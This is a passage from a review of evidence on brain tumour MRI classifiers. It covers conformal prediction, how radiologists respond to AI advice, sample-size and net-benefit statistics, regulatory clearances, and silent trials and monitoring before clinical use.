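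Conformal prediction is still uncommon in work on brain tumour MRI, but *SpeedCP* (2025) includes an experiment that used 2,000 images to train a convolutional network, 2,400 for calibration and 600 for testing, repeated over 50 trials. The method adapts the limit to the network's internal representation of each image. Among images with the same predicted label, it came close to the intended 90% coverage, while the standard method needed larger prediction sets. Coverage by predicted label is useful to a doctor, who sees that label and not the true one. But the score was the difference between the network's output and a numerical label, which suits a yes-or-no question better than four diagnoses with no natural order. The experiment also didn't test whether coverage holds at a different hospital.

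Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to outlining gliomas, rather than classifying them, in data from two American universities.

### What the UCSF study tested

UCSF's July 2026 announcement about uncertainty scores describes the study of meningioma outlines by Guennoun and colleagues covered in the previous section. The study is about segmentation, not classification, and its preprint leaves the scores' effect on radiologists' work and decisions to future research.

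The preprint *Segmenting with Confidence* compares four ways of producing a range meant to contain a tumour's true volume 95% of the time. It uses 68 scans from 43 patients whose tumours a neuroradiologist had outlined. For each voxel, five networks estimated the probability of tumour and how certain that estimate was. Software then drew a strict outline, containing only voxels that were probably tumour even at the low end of the estimated probability, and an inclusive one, containing voxels that might be tumour at the high end. The volumes inside the two outlines formed the range.

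| Method | Scans with the true volume in the range |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20% of units off | 66% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50% of units off | 72% |
| Five evidential networks of one design | 87% |
| Five evidential networks of three designs | 93% |

Mixing designs probably helped because the networks failed on different scans. The advantage over a single design was only about four scans, so it could be partly luck. The ranges tended to be wider for tumours that a neuroradiologist had rated as difficult, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a few cases, including the one rated hardest, the outline missed the tumour completely.

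The external test on 353 patients used the ensemble with one design and measured how well its outlines overlapped the reference outlines. The test is therefore better evidence that the outlines are accurate at another hospital than that the ranges are reliable. A reliable range could help a doctor decide whether a meningioma has really grown between two scans.

### How radiologists respond to right and wrong advice

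Referral helps only if the radiologist makes good use of it, and doctors often reject correct AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 doctors and trainees to look for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the image. Ignoring correct advice hurt their performance more than following wrong advice, and they ignored correct advice more often when they were uncertain.

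*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises what appears to be the journal version. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and the advice was right 80% of the time. Compared with no advice, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 but didn't significantly shorten reading time. A reader who was right on 80% of scans without advice would be right on about 88% with it.

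The balance between harm from rejecting correct advice and harm from following wrong advice depends on how often the AI is right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejected 10% of the correct advice and followed 30% of the wrong advice would make four errors by rejecting correct advice and three by following wrong advice. At a hospital where the classifier was right only half the time, the same reader would average 2.5 and 7.5 of these errors per 50 predictions. The study is therefore good evidence against distrusting an accurate program too much, but it doesn't justify trusting a program that nobody has tested locally.

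Other studies also find that clinicians rely too little on AI. *Calibrating Reliance* describes six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, in which more than 300 medical professionals made their own diagnosis before receiving the AI's. The advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring useful advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance* describes a study in which AI improved some radiologists' results and worsened others', a harm that averages can hide.

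Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues offer an explanation in a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as more independent than they were. If a blurred slice misleads both the radiologist and the program, their agreement adds little evidence. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a person alone than to a person assisted by AI. That favours selective prediction over showing a score beside every scan, if the model's high-confidence answers are reliable enough to go unchecked. The results on new sources suggest that brain tumour classifiers aren't yet that reliable.

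### Does showing the confidence help?

A single overall accuracy figure seems to be of little use. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy didn't improve participants' decisions, but they decided better when told how it had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. They didn't report understanding the system better, so asking users whether an explanation is helpful may be a poor way to evaluate it.

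The format of the advice matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists received advice from a large language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Conformal prediction may carry the same risk because it also produces a list, although its sets have a measured coverage, unlike the language model's lists.

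The closest reader study on brain tumours also used language models. According to ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026), two neuroradiologists and three trainees diagnosed 127 tumours confirmed by tissue, then reconsidered each case after reading the models' suggestions. The trainees improved, but some of the improvement may have come from a structured radiology report that only the models had received, or from looking at each case a second time. The study used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind current models, and didn't test a calibrated confidence score.

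Developers have nevertheless begun using classifiers' confidence to guide doctors. Almazaydeh and Al Tawil (2026), in *Deep learning-based prognostic modeling of brain tumors*, convert a brain MRI classifier's confidence into four triage levels. Their best-calibrated network had an expected calibration error of only 0.0021, but they found that 3.23% of the public dataset leaked between training and test data as copies in another file format. Such overlap can make calibration look better than it is, so the four levels need testing on new patients before anyone uses them to decide which scans can wait.

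*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in breast screening, a system for indicating when AI advice is reliable was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that about 5% of the women with a negative result had cancer. Fewer than 1% of women have cancer at an ordinary screening, so the test cases must have contained far more cancers than a clinic would see. The result is therefore little help in estimating how many alarms or referrals radiologists would face in a clinic.

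The method that worked in the study Wang discusses would suit brain tumours well. Instead of "glioma, 97%", a radiologist might read that the classifier had answered "glioma" for 40 similar ring-shaped masses at the same hospital and that tissue diagnosis had confirmed 28 of them. The hospital would need an archive of its own cases with tissue diagnoses, including tumour types the classifier was never trained to name.

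## What should be shown before such a classifier is used on patients?

Before a hospital uses a brain tumour classifier, its developer should show that the classifier performs one stated task safely on complete scans from ordinary patients. Accuracy on the public test images can't show this, because most of them are single, hand-picked slices. Few studies provide much stronger evidence. Almudaimeegh and colleagues rated 117 experimental studies on their readiness for clinical use, giving 13 the best rating and 71 the worst.

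### One network, three possible jobs

A hospital could use the same network to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, to give a second opinion or to replace a biopsy. A mistake does different harm in each case, so the developer needs different evidence for each use.

| Use | What a wrong answer can do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | Delay a scan that a radiologist will still read | Waiting times with and without the software |
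| Second opinion | Talk a radiologist out of a correct diagnosis | Radiologists' diagnoses with and without the software |
| Replacing a biopsy | Lead to treatment for the wrong disease | Agreement with tissue and molecular tests, and how patients fare |

A classifier meant to replace biopsy needs the strongest evidence. When Park and colleagues' ensemble classified a tumour as glioblastoma with low uncertainty, roughly one patient in 13 actually had a metastasis. Without a biopsy, those patients would have started treatment for the wrong tumour. The National Brain Tumor Society's *AI-assisted Diagnosis of Malignant Brain Tumors* describes a multi-centre project that aims to reduce biopsies by classifying gliomas, metastases and lymphomas on MRI. Even a very accurate classifier of this kind wouldn't provide the molecular results that doctors use to plan treatment.

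A classifier's second opinion can do harm even if a biopsy follows. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation einer KI-Software zur Klassifikation intrakranieller Tumoren in der Magnetresonanztomographie*, Kondova (2025) notes that doctors who suspect lymphoma should avoid giving corticosteroids before the biopsy, because the drugs can distort the tissue diagnosis. If the classifier confidently mislabels a lymphoma as a glioma, doctors could stop suspecting lymphoma and give the drugs too early.

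Queue ordering carries the least risk, as long as a radiologist still reads every scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate category for it. Innolitics' *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* reproduces the definition, which covers software that notifies clinicians when time-sensitive images are ready for review. According to RegDataLab's *QFM — Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions Class II*, the software gives no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. The FDA (2025) cleared one such program, Annalise Enterprise, in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A program that displayed "glioma, 97%" would go beyond this definition, and evidence about queue ordering wouldn't be enough to support its use.

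A queue also consists of whole scans, each made up of many slices. Suppose a program flags a scan whenever it labels any slice as a tumour. With 25 slices per scan and a specificity of 99% per slice, it would flag 22% of tumour-free scans if its errors were independent (1 − 0.99²⁵). The true figure would probably be lower because errors on neighbouring slices tend to occur together, but the accuracy per slice isn't enough to calculate it. The developer has to test the complete program, including the rule that combines the slice labels into one answer.

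### The case for queue ordering, claim by claim

A developer who proposes queue ordering is claiming that radiologists will report tumours sooner and that other patients won't be harmed as a result. This claim depends on at least seven narrower ones, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The test patients are new | Separate data by patient, then search for copies, including mirrored ones | A patient or image in both training and test data |
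| The diagnoses are right | Tissue where doctors took it, expert readings and later scans elsewhere | Labels of unknown origin, or experts who often disagree |
| The network uses signs of disease | Take all classes from the same scanners and run the file-header test | File properties alone predict the diagnosis |
| Preparation doesn't change the answer | Run the same scans through two preprocessing pipelines | Many scans get a different answer |
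| The software works for each scanner and patient group | Report sensitivity separately for each | One group does clearly worse, or is too small to judge |
| The probabilities fit the local share of tumours | Check calibration on consecutive local scans | Far more or fewer than 10 in 100 scans with a stated 10% show a tumour |
| Doubtful scans reach a radiologist in time | Feed in blurred, incomplete and unusual scans | Scans drop out of the queue or wait without limit |

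A classifier used to sort a queue needs a different reference standard from one used to name a tumour type. The standard must show whether a tumour is present, and tissue isn't available for every patient because doctors don't operate on healthy brains and often only monitor a small meningioma. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with tumours and operates on 60. The software flags 58 of those 60, but only 28 of the 40 being monitored. A study limited to patients with tissue results would report a sensitivity of 97%, but the sensitivity for all 100 is 86%. For patients without tissue results, developers can use later scans and agreement between several radiologists, although these are less certain than tissue.

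The queue also contains other emergencies. University of Michigan Medical School's *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI* lists haemorrhage and stroke as needing immediate attention. A four-class classifier has no class for either. If it labels a stroke "no tumour", every flagged tumour moves ahead of that patient, including slow-growing ones that could have waited a week. A safety test that counts only tumours would miss this harm. The same risk is a reason to doubt that a tumour-only classifier is the right tool for ordering a general queue of head scans.

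### How many patients are enough?

A sensitivity measured on a few patients is only an estimate. If the software finds a share *p* of *n* tumours, one standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies it to four tests that all give a sensitivity of 95%. The last column assumes that one scan in ten shows a tumour.

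| Tumours found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Consecutive scans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | 200 |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% | 1,000 |
| 380 of 400 | 92% to 97% | 4,000 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93% to 96% | 10,000 |

A developer who found 95 of 100 tumours therefore couldn't rule out that the software misses one in nine. The uncertainty grows when a hospital breaks the results down by scanner or tumour type, because each group contains fewer tumours. In the first row, 19 correct answers on 20 tumours from an older scanner are compatible with anything from finding almost all such tumours to missing nearly a quarter.

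The formula assumes that each observation is independent, which slices from one patient are not. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of slices by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of slices per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results for slices from the same patient. The Figshare set has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, so *m* is 13.15. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is about 7.1, and the slices give about as much information as 430 independent ones.

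| Correlation within a patient | Equivalent number of independent slices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,064 |
| 0.2 | about 890 |
| 0.5 | about 430 |
| 1 | 233 |

For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way if all 3,064 slices are treated as independent. With the equivalent of 430 independent slices, it is about 2.1 points, which is wider than many of the differences that papers report between networks. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and patients with unusually many slices reduce the equivalent number further.

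Researchers don't have to guess the correlation between a patient's images if they resample whole patients when calculating a confidence interval, or score one answer per patient. Asare resampled individual images, which was the only option that covered the whole collection because most of its patients are unidentified. This probably made his intervals too narrow. EfficientNetV2-M's interval, for example, runs from 94.5% to 96.6%.

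### Does acting on the answers do more good than harm?

Sensitivity and specificity don't settle whether a hospital should use the software, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Decision curve analysis puts both kinds on one scale, called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP is the number of scans with a tumour that the software moves forward, FP is the number without a tumour that it moves forward, and *n* is the total number of scans. The threshold pₜ is the lowest probability of a tumour at which the hospital would want a scan moved forward. A threshold of 10% means that the hospital would accept nine unnecessary prioritisations to bring one tumour forward, so each unnecessary one offsets a ninth of the benefit of bringing a tumour forward. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, since hospitals will disagree about how many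 unnecessary prioritisations to accept for each tumour.

Asare calculated net benefit for queue ordering, treating thresholds from 5% to 30% as relevant. He reweighted the composite's test folder so that 10% of images showed a tumour, and adjusted the probabilities to match. A perfect program would then have a net benefit of 0.100.

| Strategy | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
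| Prioritise nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prioritise everything | 0.053 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

At the 10% threshold, ViT-L/16 would miss 0.7 tumours per 1,000 scans and unnecessarily prioritise 4.5 tumour-free scans. Swin-V2-S would miss 4.4 tumours and prioritise no tumour-free scans. Asare writes that, compared with prioritising every scan, the networks avoid 86 to 89 of every 100 unnecessary prioritisations. The figure is actually per 100 scans, of which 90 are tumour-free, so the maximum is 90 and the networks come closer to it than his wording implies.

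These results are too good to carry over to a hospital because they come from the composite's test folder, which has copied images and source confounding. On Asare's external images, MedSigLIP-448 labelled about 22% of tumours "no tumour". At that rate, a queue that followed the model's labels would leave about 22 tumours unflagged per 1,000 scans, instead of the 0.7 to 4.4 above. A lower cut-off might catch some of them but would also cause more false alarms.

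Asare warns that his analysis doesn't show clinical utility, because it includes no patient outcomes, radiologists or measured workflow. His formula also assumes that a missed tumour stays in the standard queue, without accounting for the scans that the software moves ahead of it.

Suppose 100 scans are waiting to be read and ten show a tumour. In random order, a scan's average position in the queue is 50.5. If the software flags nine of the tumours and nine other scans, those 18 move to the front, with an average position of 9.5, and the other 82 fall to an average of 59.5. The missed tumour is among those 82, so on average it waits longer than it would without the software. A hospital can limit this harm by setting a maximum wait for unflagged scans.

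### What reporting checklists can and can't do

Two checklists set out what researchers should report about such a study. The 2024 update of CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, has 44 items. Researchers should state where the images came from, how they chose them, and how they defined the reference standard. They should also state whether they separated the training and test data by image, patient or institution, and how they tested the model on outside data. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, has 27 main items for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It places more emphasis on the intended use, the sample size, calibration and differences between patient groups.

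*Comment on Rastogi et al. Brain Tumor Detection and Prediction in MRI* (2026) cites TRIPOD+AI in criticising a classifier trained on Kaggle images. Besides patient-level splits and calibration, it asks researchers to choose their preprocessing and settings using only the training data. Breaking that rule can raise a test score even when the training and test data share no images. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and tests each on a separate, independent set of 400 images. The best of the 20 would score about 97% on average, by luck alone. Developers usually test all the settings on the same images, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

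A researcher can answer every item honestly and still publish a misleading figure. They might correctly report using the composite's official split, but even the audit with the lowest count found copies of 29% of the test images in the training set. Reviewers can't find hidden copies by reading a paper. Almudaimeegh and colleagues rated 82 of their 117 studies as having a low risk of bias from patient flow and data leakage, although many of those studies outlined tumours in BraTS scans, where separating patients is easier.

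Vangala and colleagues therefore want the file-header test to become routine, like these checklists, and to be used alongside accuracy. The test takes minutes, and others can repeat the result. A published list of patient groups and copies would likewise let outsiders check a claim of independence.

### What regulators have authorised

The American and European products described here measure tumours rather than name them. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Oncology Virtual Expert, which outlines gliomas in adults whose tumour type pathologists have already established. Under its official terms, it is "not to be used for primary diagnosis". The FDA cleared it because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier product, NS-HGlio. The manufacturer compared both programs with expert outlines on 425 examinations of 100 patients. According to Innolitics' *CMN Capillary Function with Oncology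 Virtual Expert*, the new program's mean Dice score was 0.706 for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast and 0.822 for the wider abnormal area. Results were consistent across scanner makers, field strengths and tumour types. These results are useful evidence about measuring gliomas, but they do not show whether software can tell a glioma from a metastasis.

Product descriptions can blur the difference. Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears MRI-Based AI Software for Assessment of Brain Metastases*, writes that the program Brain Mets offers faster detection, but the terms of use in Innolitics' *Neosoma Brain Mets* limit it to metastases that doctors have already diagnosed and exclude detecting tumours for diagnosis. In Europe, Sectra's *mdbrain* lists a CE-marked package with a module called "Tumor Differentiation", which sounds like a classifier. According to deepc's *mdbrain tumour segmentation*,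 the module separates the core of a glioma from the swelling around it.

It is hard to prove that the FDA has authorised no brain tumour classifier. The agency's September 2026 list of AI devices has 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list is not comprehensive, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, because staff find entries mainly by searching for AI terms in public summaries and by device category.

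China has approved a product that does name tumours. Huanqiu's *安德医智与浪潮共同携手发力* (2021), a company press release, reports that in 2020 the national regulator approved BioMind's software as a class III device for assisted diagnosis of brain tumours on MRI. Its current status is less clear, because the Beijing Medical Products Administration's *北京市创新、优先及人工智能医疗器械产品名单* (2025) includes two other AI products from the company but not this one.

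Kondova's thesis reports a rare test of this software outside China. The software first searches for a lesion, then chooses among 24 tumour types and rules out some that don't occur in the part of the brain where the lesion is. She and her colleagues ran it on scans of 138 patients in Mainz, Germany, and had two radiologists read the same patients' scans.

| Measure | Software | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
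|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours detected (97 patients) | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Tumour-free patients cleared (41) | 63.4% | 100% | 100% |
| First diagnosis correct | 63% | 89% | 92% |
| One of two diagnoses correct | 74% | 93% | 98% |

The radiologists had an advantage because they could use every sequence and knew the patient's age, while the software used only two kinds of image. However, the researchers included only tumour types on which the software had trained, which favours the software. One author works for BioMind. The stated reference standard was tissue, which can hardly apply to the 41 patients without a lesion. With so few such patients, the true specificity could be anywhere from 47% to 78%.

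With those detection rates, the software would be poor at ordering a queue of scans. If 10% of scans showed a tumour, it would flag about 42 of every 100, and only nine of those would show one. Its net benefit at a threshold of 10% would be 0.057, well below the 0.096 to 0.099 in Asare's example. Above a threshold of about 22%, a hospital would do better to leave its queue unchanged. The patients in Mainz had scans because of a suspected or known tumour, so the figures for a general queue could differ.

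The exclusions may matter even more to a hospital, because a program can't put a queue of scans in order if it can't process half of them. The researchers started with 361 patients and left out 180 because their scans lacked a required sequence. They excluded another 43 because of earlier brain surgery.

European law would treat a brain tumour classifier as a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for these devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed a later date. In Great Britain, manufacturers register devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and many can still rely on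 a CE mark. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required them to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

### From a silent trial to a prospective study

In a silent trial, the software runs on every new scan at a hospital, but nobody who treats the patients can see its answers. Researchers later compare the answers with the final diagnoses. This exposes problems that don't appear in a prepared dataset, such as missing sequences, patients with implants and rare diseases. It also measures the share of scans at that hospital that show a tumour, which the hospital needs to set a threshold. The developer should freeze the software and the threshold before the trial, so that nobody can tune either to the results.

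The time this takes depends on how common tumours are. A hospital that does 20 head scans per working day needs 50 working days to collect 100 tumours if 10% of scans show one. If only 2% do, it needs 250 working days, or about a year. Smaller hospitals could pool their results if each hospital's results are also reported separately.

A silent trial can't show what happens once people act on the answers. Radiologists might read unflagged scans less carefully, or start to ignore the flags after too many false alarms. To measure this, researchers have to switch the software on for some patients and not for others. It is better to randomise whole days or weeks than individual scans, because moving one scan forward delays the others in the queue, including those in the comparison group. The main results would be the time until a radiologist reports a tumour, the time until treatment starts, and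 the delay for patients with strokes and other urgent conditions.

Even stronger projects such as Prima, the University of Michigan's general model for brain MRI, still have far to go. According to the University of Michigan Medical School, the team tested Prima on more than 30,000 examinations over a year, covering more than 50 diagnoses, and it could also identify which cases should take priority. elektroniknet's *AI Diagnosis for Acute Medicine* describes the model as still in clinical validation, with prospective workflow studies planned and first talks with the FDA under way.

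### Updates and monitoring

Evidence that one version of a network is reliable may not apply to the next. Asare trained ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny twice on larger images, changing only the batch size (the number of images per training step) and the brightness normalisation. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.2%. The second version corrected six of the first version's errors but misclassified 33 images that the first had got right. Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same recent scans and examine every changed answer, especially tumours that only the old version found. They should use new scans for each comparison, because repeated testing on one set gradually leads them to fit the network to it.

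The FDA's clearance letter for the glioma software requires the manufacturer to review, approve and document every design change, even if the change doesn't need a new application, and to report adverse events. The agency also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer lists the updates it expects to make and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. These plans suit small adjustments, such as recalibration for a new scanner, better than adding a new diagnosis or use.

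Queue ordering is fairly easy to monitor, since a radiologist later reports on every scan. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients with tumours a month and investigates whenever the software misses four or more in a month. If sensitivity stays at 95%, there will be a false alarm about once every five years. If sensitivity falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm each month is 35%, so the hospital will notice after about three months on average. By then the software will have missed about nine tumours, compared with about three at 95% sensitivity.

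The hospital can get an earlier warning by tracking the share of scans that the software flags or fails to process. These figures can change within days of a scanner upgrade, before anyone knows the final diagnoses. A change is a reason to check the software's answers, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

### Could strict demands delay help?

Where there are few radiologists, the alternative to imperfect software may be a scan that nobody reads for weeks. EMJ's *AI Model Reads Brain MRI in Seconds* reports that growing demand for MRI lengthens waiting times and that this disproportionately affects patients in poor and rural areas. A comparison with two experienced radiologists in Mainz has little relevance to a hospital that has none. If regulators required large randomised trials for every use, only rich health systems might be able to run them, and patients elsewhere would be harmed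 by the delay.

This argument supports matching the evidence to the risk more strongly than it supports skipping local tests. A hospital with few radiologists is likely to differ most from the places that supplied the training data, with older scanners, shorter protocols and tumours that patients report late. It also has fewer people who would notice a mistake. Reordering the queue also doesn't let radiologists read more scans. In the example of 100 waiting scans, the average place stays at 50.5 because every scan that moves forward pushes others back.

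Software that reads scans where no radiologist is available could help much more than software that only orders the reading queue, but it would be making diagnoses, and an error might go uncorrected. A trial would then need to test whether patients do better with it than with their current care or with any remote reading service the hospital could afford instead. Most of the checks for queue-ordering software are inexpensive. A search for duplicate images and a file-header test need only a computer, and a silent trial uses some months of scans that the hospital is making anyway.
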